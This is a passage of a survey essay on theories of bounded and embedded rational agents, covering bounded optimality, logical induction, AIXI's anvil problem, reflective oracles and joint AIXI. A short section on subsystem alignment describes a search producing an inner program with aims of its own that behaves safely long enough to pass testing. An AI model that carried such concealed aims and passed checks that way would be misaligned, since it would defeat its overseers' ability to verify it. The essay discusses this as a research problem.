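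To state the difference exactly, let $f$ be an agent function, a rule that gives an action at each moment for everything the agent has observed so far. Let $V(f,\mathbf{E})$ be its expected utility over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. Classical theory asks for

$$f_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{f}V(f,\mathbf{E}),$$

with no restriction on $f$. Bounded optimality starts from a machine $M$ and the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that it can run, and asks for

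$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on that machine, including the effects of any delay. A machine with eight megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules. A best program therefore always exists and the machine can run it, but usually no program implements $f_{\text{opt}}$.

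A simplified version of Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting machine shows how the standard works. The machine scores 1 for a letter in the right bin and 0 otherwise. A fast program takes 2 seconds and is right 90% of the time, while a slow one takes 30 seconds and is always right. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act on the best answer it has.

| Arrival of the next letter | Fast program | Slow program | Fast, then slow |
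|---|---|---|---|
| After exactly 10 seconds | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| After exactly 40 seconds | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| At a random moment within 40 seconds | 0.855 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With a 10-second deadline, a perfect program that takes longer is useless, so a program that makes mistakes but finishes in time is the optimal choice of the two. Russell and Subramanian prove that with any known deadline, the best choice from a set of such programs is the most accurate one that finishes in time.

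If the deadline is uncertain, running several programs in sequence can be better than running one. In the last row, the combined program has only the fast answer if the letter arrives between 2 and 32 seconds, and the perfect answer after that, which gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.875. Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks of different speeds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

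### Optimal up to a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster chip may have a different best program. The theory of algorithms avoids a similar problem by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same. Let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the worst result that program $l$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine running $k$ times faster. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

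$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ge V^*(l',M,n).$$

The program needs only a faster machine to match any rival on hard enough problems. The slow mail program passes even with a 10-second deadline, because it would finish in time on a machine three times as fast. Exhaustive chess search would fail on ever larger boards if some quicker program played tolerably on them, because the search's running time grows exponentially and no fixed speed-up can offset that growth.

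Under this looser standard, a single program can handle every deadline. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 unit of time, then the best for 2, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose a rival program has to answer at time $t$. The smallest power of two that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and all the procedures up to and including the one for that deadline take less than $4t$ in total. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program will therefore have an answer at least as good as the rival's by time $t$, without knowing the deadline in advance.

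Russell and Subramanian proved their strict results only for very simple agents. They also claimed that AI as a whole could be usefully described as the study of bounded optimality, though they said this view might or might not last.

### Beliefs without logical omniscience

Limited computation affects beliefs as well as actions. Standard probability theory requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of every theorem that follows from them, a property called logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a replacement that uses an imaginary stock market.

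A share in a mathematical statement pays \$1 if the statement is true. If the market prices the share at 60 cents on a given day, that price serves as a probability of 60%. A separate process keeps proving statements, which settles the value of more and more shares. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the logical induction criterion, which a market meets if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

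Suppose a quick program can recognise some class of true statements long before anyone proves them, but the market keeps pricing them at 60 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect 40 cents of profit and buy the next. Its winnings grow without limit, though it never risks more than 60 cents. A market that meets the criterion must therefore learn to price such statements near \$1, often well before their proofs arrive. But if no quick program can predict some remote digits of pi, the market can keep giving each possible digit a probability of about 10%, even though arithmetic determines the digits.

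The construction starts from the fact that every trader has prices at which it makes no trades. Suppose one trader orders $0.7-p$ shares of a statement at price $p$, where a negative order means selling, and a second orders $2(0.4-p)$. Together they order $1.5-3p$ shares, which is zero when the price is 50 cents. At that price, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. The full method combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader", caps how much each trader can lose, and each day sets prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain. No single trader can then win without limit, because its winnings would eventually outweigh all the capped losses and the supertrader would win too, which the prices prevent.

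Logical induction is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction, but it is far too slow for practical use. Each day it has to search for prices that balance the orders of more traders. Its guarantee also applies to the long run and places little constraint on the price on any particular day. It limits the traders' computation much more than the market's, so it is still an idealised reasoner, though one without logical omniscience.

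Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices in their theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each hypothesis specifies which option to take and what reward to expect. The agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those whose predicted rewards hold up. Suppose it can repeatedly choose between a sure 60 cents and a bet that pays \$1 if some remote digit of pi is even. If no quick program can predict these digits, the agent learns to value the bet at 50 cents and takes the sure payment. An ideal agent would know each digit and bet whenever it was even.

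### Learning theory with limited computation

Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, starting from AIXI. Kosoy sees AIXI as a useful toy model of how a preference for simple hypotheses combines with planning, but considers its lack of computational limits a major weakness.

Limiting the running time of the programs that AIXI considers usually produces agents that are computable but still impractically slow, according to Kosoy. Other agents learn and plan efficiently, but only in worlds with few possible states. A world of 100 on-off switches has $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. Kosoy therefore wants a "frugal" language for hypotheses, which can describe a rich world briefly and let an agent find a good plan in a reasonable time. It might describe the world as parts that hardly interact, or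 as processes on different timescales.

Limiting computation also changes what the theorems can assume. Results about Solomonoff induction and AIXI usually assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This is almost certainly false for a limited agent, which can use only hypotheses that take little computation, because the real world takes a lot. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism responds to this problem by allowing a hypothesis to describe only some features of the world. The agent then plans for the worst case in the features left undescribed. A researcher who started by assuming unlimited computation would have had less reason to look for such a theory.

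Kosoy argues that safety requires this level of understanding. If people don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI either lacks that aspect or has it without anyone knowing why. In the first case the AI is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and in the second it is probably misaligned. The claim about misalignment depends on Kosoy's belief that few possible designs are safe, so people are unlikely to find one by accident. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but less sure that the solution would arrive in time.

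### Doing the work once

AIXI gives more weight to worlds with short descriptions, but such worlds can still take a lot of computation to predict. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that AIXI therefore leaves out the savings from doing this computation once and reusing the results.

One of Sunehag's examples is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell combines with its right-hand neighbour. If cell $k$ now contains $c_k$, its next value is

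$$c'_k=c_k\oplus c_{k+1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the value of one cell after 1,024 steps. Simulating every step takes 524,800 updates, but there is a shortcut. After two steps,

$$c''_k=c'_k\oplus c'_{k+1}=(c_k\oplus c_{k+1})\oplus(c_{k+1}\oplus c_{k+2})=c_k\oplus c_{k+2},$$

because the middle cell appears twice and cancels out. The same thing happens each time the number of steps doubles. The answer after 1,024 steps is therefore the starting value of the cell combined with that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program that uses this rule only has to read along the row and combine two values.

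To an agent with free computation, the two programs are equally good, since they give the same answers. A limited agent can do far more with the second. Sunehag measures the difference by comparing two versions of a system that differ only in what they have stored. Let $w_r(\lambda)$ be the least work a system needs to reach a given level of performance, starting from internal state $r$ and with at most $\lambda$ symbols of outside help. If $r^+$ includes the stored item and $r^-$ doesn't, the item saves

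$$w_{r^-}(\lambda)-w_{r^+}(\lambda).$$

The help has to be the same in both cases, since a good enough hint could replace the stored item. Sunehag uses "grasp" for what a system can achieve at each level of work with a fixed amount of help, and "grind" for success through sheer quantity of work.

Sunehag's work-bounded agent must also use computation to find, store and look up such shortcuts. If finding the rule for the cells took five million steps and each use saved about half a million, the rule would be worth finding only if the agent expected to use it more than about ten times. Much of what people regard as skilled thinking, such as writing reusable software or learning to recognise chess positions, consists of doing work now to save more work later. An agent with unlimited computation has no reason to do this.

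### Why copying part of an ideal can backfire

A limited agent doesn't always do best by getting as close to the ideal as it can. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

A limited agent can do worse by copying only part of what an ideal agent does. An ideal agent considers every option and values each one exactly. Suppose a limited agent can consider every option but can't value them all accurately. It has one familiar option, which it correctly values at 5, and 100 unfamiliar options that are all worth nothing. Each unfamiliar option independently has a 5% chance of being estimated at 10. If the agent considers everything and picks the option with the highest estimate, its chance of choosing a worthless one is $1-0.95^{100}$, or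 more than 99%. If it ignores the unfamiliar options, it gets 5 every time. It could consider everything and do better by distrusting surprisingly high estimates, but it would then need to know how unreliable its estimates are. The ideal agent doesn't need this information because its values are exact.

The theorem implies that each step towards the ideal needs its own justification, not that every step hurts. AI researchers had been designing programs that would eventually find the right action, and then trying to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian had a similar doubt, which they admitted was unproven, about whether such designs were good starting points for finding the best program for a real machine. They conceded that researchers had probably been right to put capability in principle first when the field was young, and in chess that approach did lead from Shannon's outline to Deep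 Blue.

Weatherson argues in *The End of Decision Theory* that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider does decide, and that this helps to explain real behaviour when the differences between that decider and real people are small enough to ignore. But Weatherson thinks people shouldn't do what such deciders do, or even try to become more like them, because much of what ideal deciders do makes sense only because of those differences. In Musgrave's terms, Weatherson treats the idealisation as a negligibility assumption, which has to be checked for each thing it is meant to explain.

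Some questions about limited agents don't arise for ideal ones. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* gives the example of a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which are similar to the Xi'an noodles but worse, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. An ideal agent wouldn't switch, because adding a worse dish doesn't change the value of the other two.

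Aronowitz compares two accounts of the diner that use the same mathematics. In the first, the diner has fixed, consistent preferences but can observe them only through noise, so the diner's choices don't always reflect them. Seeing that the Xi'an noodles clearly beat another dish is evidence that the noodles are good. In the second, the diner's preferences are just a tendency to produce such noisy judgements, so the choices always reflect the preferences, but the preferences are inconsistent.

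Both accounts predict the same choices in every situation, and decision theory gives no way to tell which is right. An ideal agent's preferences are consistent and its choices always reflect them, so the theory doesn't need to specify where in the agent the preferences are. Aronowitz says that ideal agents have no inner workings. Adding even a simple penalty for time makes inner workings matter, because two agents that would eventually give the same answers may take very different amounts of time. Anyone who wanted to say what an inconsistent AI system really prefers would face the same difficulty.

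### Deciding how much to think

Building limits into the model creates its own problem, an infinite regress. If thinking takes time and effort, an agent should decide how much to think before it acts. But that decision also takes thought, so the agent should first decide how much thought to give it, and so on. In Thorstad's example, someone choosing how much to save for retirement can also choose a method for working out the amount, a method for choosing that method, and so on.

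Russell and Subramanian's definition avoids part of the problem because the best program doesn't have to prove that it is the best. However, a designer or a learning process still has to find that program, and designers don't have time to compare $2^{2^{26}}$ programs. Bounded optimality is therefore also an idealisation, because it includes the agent's limits but ignores those of whoever has to find the program.

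Thorstad considers two common answers to the regress and rejects both. One is that the agent should satisfice, stopping once it has thought enough, but choosing what counts as enough can take further thought. The other, which follows Simon, is to call an action rational whenever it results from an appropriate way of deciding. Thorstad objects that this counts too many actions as rational, and gives the example of a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may be quite reasonable in general, because checking them all would take too long, but that doesn't make this particular answer reasonable.

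Thorstad's solution is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if no available action has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no available alternative has higher expected utility after accounting for the resources it uses. The same test applies at each higher level. An agent faces only the levels at which it has a choice, which for people may be the first few. If deliberating at some level would use more resources than it is worth, the rational choice is not to deliberate at that level.

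This convincingly answers the claim that a limited agent has no well-defined problem to solve. Each level has its own best option, and an agent can take that option without having worked out that it is best. The answer is less helpful to an agent that wants to know when to stop thinking, because Thorstad offers a standard for judging decisions, not a procedure for making them. In practice, people seem to rely on signals that take little effort to use, such as a feeling of uncertainty, and chess programs use simple rules to limit how far they look ahead.

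### Which limits belong to the machine?

Another complaint is that theories of limited agents depend on details of the machine. AIXI has a single definition once a programming language is chosen, while the bounded-optimal program is different for every processor and memory size. Asymptotic bounded optimality partly answers this by ignoring constant differences in speed. Russell and Subramanian also speculated that good designs would stay much the same across a fairly wide range of machines, excluding those so small that every extra byte matters and those powerful enough to compute the ideal action.

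In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) tries to answer a deeper version of the complaint, raised by the philosopher Jennifer Carr. People who defend limited standards of rationality usually make allowances for a small memory or slow processing, but not for overconfidence or bias. Carr sees no principled reason to allow for some and not others, since all of these are limitations.

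Thorstad proposes to hold fixed only an agent's cognitive architecture, the parts of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory's capacity is part of the architecture, but the beliefs it contains at any moment aren't. Someone with an unreliable habit of reasoning could have used a better one with the same brain, so the habit is open to criticism. Thorstad doesn't claim that the line between the architecture and the rest of the mind is perfectly sharp, and compares it to the line between ignorance that people can and can't be blamed for.

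For a conventional computer, Thorstad's line between machine and program falls roughly between hardware and software. It is harder to draw for a language model, whose abilities come from weights set in training. Sunehag notes that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean the weights alone and sometimes the whole system around them, including programs that check its answers and try again. If the weights count as part of the machine, only the prompts and the surrounding software can vary, and a badly trained model may still be bounded-optimal. If they count as part of the program, the model is bounded-optimal only if no other set of weights that fits on the same hardware would do better, and nobody knows how good the best of those would be.

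## The case that the ideal leaves out agents that are part of their world

An ideal agent may need more than a limit on computation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI and most other theories of rational action place the agent outside its world, and that this removes problems a real agent has to solve.

"Embedded Agency" compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same materials as everything around her, so she can study and improve herself, and other things can damage her. The world may even contain copies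 of her, which makes it unclear exactly what she controls. Nobody has a theory of agents like Emmy that is as good as AIXI is for agents like Alexei.

They agree that AIXI can explain something even though it is impossible to run. But they think it explains only one part of what a real agent does, which is to update roughly as Bayes's rule requires over hypotheses that are roughly good enough. An embedded agent, meaning one that is a physical part of its world, also has problems of a different kind. In Weisberg's terms, they deny that AIXI is a good minimalist model, because it leaves out something that matters.

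### Four problems that AIXI never meets

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four areas, which they regard as aspects of a single problem. In decision theory, the difficulty is working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. AIXI's formula treats the action as an input from outside the world, but an embedded agent's choice is part of the world, and the agent may be able to deduce it. Suppose an agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and already knows that it will take the \$10. The probability of any result, given that it takes the \$5, is then 0/0, which is undefined.

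Agents that rely on proof can do worse. For example, an agent that knows its own code might choose between \$5 and \$10 by searching for proofs about what each choice would pay. It takes the \$5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the \$10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get nothing".

1. If $P$ has a proof, the agent will eventually find it and take the \$5.
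2. The agent then gets \$5, as $P$ requires. The claim about the \$10 is also true, because in logic a false condition implies anything.
3. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove $P$.

With enough time to search, the agent takes the \$5. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real AI systems to do this. They use the example to show that researchers lack a sound definition of "what would happen if" for an agent that can reason about itself. Making the agent uncertain about its own actions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An agent might always turn left for a reason unrelated to the right-hand path. It believes that only a cosmic ray in its circuits could make it turn right, and that it would then be malfunctioning in other ways too.

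Work on embedded world-models concerns agents too small to hold a true description of the world. This difficulty led Kosoy to infra-Bayesianism. A Bayesian agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever or get causes wrong if none of its hypotheses is true.

Robust delegation is the problem of trusting a more capable successor. It includes the tiling problem and the problem of passing on goals that nobody can state exactly. Small errors in the stated goals matter because strong optimisation magnifies them. Similarly, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone should expect them to play less well than their height suggests.

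The remaining area, subsystem alignment, concerns parts of an agent that work against the whole. A search for useful programs may find one with different aims from those of the search, much as evolution produced humans, who want many things besides offspring. Testing may not reveal this. Suppose a program is safe only if it never prints anything but 1s. Some unsafe programs print 1s for a long time before their first 0, and the longest such delay grows faster with program length than any computable function. In the worst case, no practical amount of testing could establish that a program is safe. AIXI has no successor and no parts, so neither of these last two problems arises for it.

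### The anvil problem

The best-known example of what AIXI leaves out comes from Yudkowsky. He predicted that both AIXI and its resource-limited version, AIXItl, would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens" (quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*).

The prediction is based on the maximisations in AIXI's formula. When AIXI evaluates a plan, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, whatever happens in between. It can predict that an anvil will flatten a certain computer, but it can't consider the hypothesis that this computer is choosing its actions and will stop doing so. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes this as a Cartesian barrier, which only observations and actions can cross. Any approximation of AIXI that someone built would be a physical object without such a barrier.

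The full post, also called *The Problem with AIXI*, discusses Hutter's suggested remedy, in which a person watches AIXI and lowers its reward when it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI would presumably learn to put the anvil down. But the post argues that AIXI would still be certain that damage to its body can't corrupt its memories, even if it could predict the readings of a sensor pointed at where they are stored.

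AIXI might not need to understand the danger to avoid it. Its hypotheses include programs in which reward stays at zero forever once its computer is flattened, and if it gave those programs enough weight, it would leave the anvil alone. But it is hard to see how AIXI would come to believe them. People have never experienced their own deaths either, but they know they are made like other things they have seen destroyed, and AIXI can't make that comparison.

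### Why AIXI can't imagine another AIXI

A similar gap appears when two such agents meet.

1. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that a computer can run.
2. If another AIXI shares its world, what AIXI observes depends on what the other one does.
3. A program that predicted those observations exactly would have to calculate the other agent's actions.
4. No program can do this in general, because AIXI's choices depend on facts that no computer can work out, such as which programs will ever produce more output.
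5. So none of AIXI's hypotheses is a correct description of this world.

More powerful hypotheses don't solve the problem by themselves. Suppose the programs could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. Even if they could then predict the original AIXI, a new AIXI that used these programs as its hypotheses would need a stronger oracle, so it would again be missing from its own hypotheses. Agents with limited resources have the same problem. An agent that runs every program of up to a million steps before it acts takes far more than a million steps itself.

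The bound on the log loss of AIXI's predictions still holds, since it doesn't require any of AIXI's hypotheses to be true. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Game theorists had already encountered this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and always choose the best response to their beliefs. The players come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone, if each initially gave some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This probability is called a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which of those strategies the other players use.

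It is easy to find a small set of strategies that contains the best response to any mixture of its members. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

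Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. A program asks whether some program $T$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. If $\lambda_T$ is the true probability, and $T$ always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle's answer is

$$O(T,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\lambda_T>p,\\ 0 & \text{if }\lambda_T<p,\\ \text{0 or 1, possibly at random} & \text{if }\lambda_T=p.\end{cases}$$

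The oracle avoids paradox because it can answer at random. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is 1 (yes) and 1 if the answer is 0 (no). If the true probability were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1, and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0, and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, with the oracle answering 0 and 1 equally often.

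An optimal agent can use such an oracle to choose its actions. Suppose it has two actions, which it values at 0.8 and 0.6. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half. The oracle answers 1, for yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the two actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly one half, and either answer would lead to an optimal action. The agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and can appear among its own hypotheses and those of other agents. Leike and colleagues prove that the resulting set contains every computable policy as well as the best responses to a wide range of priors over the set.

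No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but one such oracle is computable in the limit. This means a program can keep revising its estimate of each answer so that the estimates approach the right value, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given moment. The program starts with a few questions and coarse probabilities, runs the programs involved for a few steps, and rejects any set of answers that already contradicts itself. It then adds questions and refines the probabilities, backtracking if it gets stuck. Each stage has only finitely many sets of answers, so the program backtracks to it only finitely often. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction from binary outputs to larger alphabets.

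A grain of truth doesn't ensure good play if the agents don't know what game they are in. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one, the matcher, wins if the coins match. Leike and colleagues show that dogmatic priors can keep the matcher playing heads, heads, tails forever while the opponent always plays heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three but could win them all. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this, and in any computable game they approach a Nash equilibrium.

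### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective oracles let AIXI's hypotheses include agents like itself. Another approach makes the agent uncertain about its own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which has beliefs about its own policy as well as its environment. AIXI assumes when planning that it will take the best action at every later step, whereas Self-AIXI predicts what it will do later and picks the best current action given that prediction.

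In the lever example, with two pulls left, AIXI expected a total of 2.4 from pulling B first and 2 from pulling A first, assuming the best possible second pull. If Self-AIXI instead expects to make its second pull at random, pulling A first is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and pulling B first is worth 1/5 × (4 + 2.5) + 4/5 × 0.5 = 1.7. It therefore pulls A, because learning about B is less useful to an agent that doubts it will act well on what it learns.

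Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI does not assume that it will always choose well. But its theory requires the optimal policy to be among the policies it considers, a condition that reflective oracles can satisfy. Self-AIXI also treats the agent and the environment as independent, so it cannot use what it learns about one as evidence about the other.

Wyeth and Hutter drop that separation in joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as one sequence and applies Solomonoff induction to the whole of it. Let $h$ be the history so far and $\nu_i$ a hypothesis about the whole sequence, with prior weight $w_i$. When joint AIXI considers an action $a$, the weight of the hypothesis becomes

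$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}.$$

Because $a$ appears in the formula, the agent's own action counts as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely so far, but one gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent will press a green button and the other gives 0.1. When joint AIXI considers pressing the button, it raises the weight of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, while AIXI would leave it at 0.5. Joint AIXI follows what philosophers call evidential decision theory.

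Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this simple model fails. Wyeth and Hutter test it in about the simplest possible environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which describes a sequence where every second bit copies the one before, but Solomonoff induction never fully learns the pattern.

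1. For a certain sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward falls below some fixed number $c<1$ infinitely often.
2. After $n$ such failures, its probability for the whole series of rewards is at most $c^n$, which tends to zero.
3. AIXI's mixture includes the copying environment with some fixed weight $w$, so its probability for the same rewards never falls below $w$.

AIXI can therefore learn the environment whatever actions are taken. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also assign probabilities to the actions, so an adversary who chooses the actions can keep shifting weight to hypotheses that don't help predict rewards.

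A small correction called normalisation, which rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, removes this failure. Solomonoff induction's probabilities can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. If joint AIXI gives 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, 0.39 is missing, and normalising raises the correct reward's probability to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in the limit in any deterministic environment of the relevant class, whatever actions it takes, as long as the percepts keep coming. The failure was therefore due to the missing probability, not a persistent belief in the wrong reward. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

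The failure also depends on an adversary choosing the actions. A joint AIXI choosing its own actions might never produce the sequence that causes the failure. That sequence can't be computable, but this doesn't rule out joint AIXI producing it, because joint AIXI's own choices aren't generally computable either. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in practice.

### Is a program that stops a death?

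In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask how an agent should interpret hypotheses that stop predicting and so leave some probability unassigned. No algorithm can identify all of these hypotheses, so researchers can't simply remove them. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter propose that it could just as naturally represent total ignorance about what comes next.

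Their "perilous" environment shows how much can depend on this. A safe action pays 1 at each step. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is a half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step $t$ count for $2^{-t}$. On the death reading, nothing follows the end, so the two policies are worth

$$V_{\text{safe}}=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}=1,\qquad V_{\text{risky}}=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

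On the ignorance reading, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which here assumes the worst future the agent can't rule out. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst future still gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy gets 1 for certain at each step and another 1 for as long as the predictions last, which comes to 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent now prefers the risky policy. If zero is also a possible reward, the worst future gives no reward, and the two readings give the same result again.

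Neither reading fully solves the anvil problem. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The death reading also implies that an agent whose rewards are all negative would seek to die, since death is worth zero.

An agent also only ever observes its own survival. Suppose it starts out thinking its world is equally likely to be safe or to have a 50% chance of destroying it at each step. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of 1/1025, even if the world is in fact dangerous and the agent was lucky.

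### Would an approximation of AIXI drop the anvil?

In *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth asks critics to state rigorously the failings they attribute to AIXI, of which the anvil problem is a prominent example. Wyeth thinks nobody has convincingly shown that an approximation of AIXI would have this problem. Hutter has also long maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself. He points out that people used to believe in immaterial souls and still mostly managed to stay alive.

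Wyeth has proposed a repair that changes how AIXI responds after something interferes with its actions. The usual definition makes AIXI behave like someone who takes over a game from a poor player and learns nothing about the rules from the earlier mistakes. In Wyeth's version, the agent ignores the record of its actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step. If engineers harmlessly disturb its hardware, it sees its arm do something it didn't choose and treats this as part of how the world works. It could then learn which physical events distort its actions and infer that an anvil would distort them permanently.

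Wyeth proves that this agent handles computable interference as well as AIXI would if the interference were part of its environment. The argument extending this result to the anvil problem is informal. It assumes a very good approximation of AIXI and engineers who disturb the hardware safely before giving the agent any dangerous powers. A rougher approximation would also make its own errors, which it might later mistake for interference.

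A reader discussing *Failures of an embodied AIXI* considers a harder case where AIXItl's output can rewrite its own code. The agent would start with no good model of self-modification, so it would very probably replace itself with something useless. The reader adds that any agent without detailed knowledge of its surroundings would have this problem, not just AIXI.

Wyeth is right that Yudkowsky's prediction goes further than the mathematics. The computability argument proves that AIXI can't represent itself correctly, but that doesn't mean AIXI will destroy itself, since it might predict from other evidence that the experiment would lead to low reward. Anyone who wanted to build such an agent would still need a positive reason to think that it would protect its hardware, and so far Wyeth's repair provides one only under favourable conditions.

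### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses this omission by combining joint prediction with reflective oracles. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The oracle allows these hypotheses to include universes that contain other agents of the same kind, so the agents can predict one another consistently.

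These agents also reason that similar agents will act alike. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $3q$ for cooperating and $q+5(1-q)=5-4q$ for defecting. The agent cooperates if $q$ is more than 5/7, so it always cooperates with an exact copy of itself, where $q=1$.

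The preference for short programs encourages such beliefs, because a universe in which two agents run the same code has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. If the true universe is among their hypotheses, the agents come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it.

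Supporters of causal decision theory dispute that this is rational. They argue that the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The new theory gives an agent a consistent way to think about its place in the world, but it depends on a particular answer to a question that Demski and Garrabrant regard as open.

### What the repairs still assume

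All of these agents still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Wyeth's later synthesis, *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), has the same limitation.

Assuming unlimited computing power removes much of what Demski and Garrabrant wanted to study. As with the tiling agents, the problem of trusting a smarter successor hardly arises. An unbounded agent also never has to delegate part of a problem to a search it doesn't understand, which is how dangerous subsystems arise. The repairs therefore make the most progress on predicting a world that contains the agent, and the least on trusting successors and subsystems.

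Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in putting the agent inside the world. In the most extreme of their 2012 models, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the computer that runs the universe, and anything in that universe can change it. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model still relies on a superintelligent designer who looks at the universe from outside and chooses which agent to put in it.

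The theorems about reflective oracles also assume that every agent has the same oracle, although many are possible and there is no obvious reason to prefer any of them. A real machine could at best run a program that approximates an oracle. It would have to act on answers that might still change, and the theorems about equilibrium don't cover how it would behave before the answers settle.

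## Do AI systems become more like the ideal as they grow more capable?

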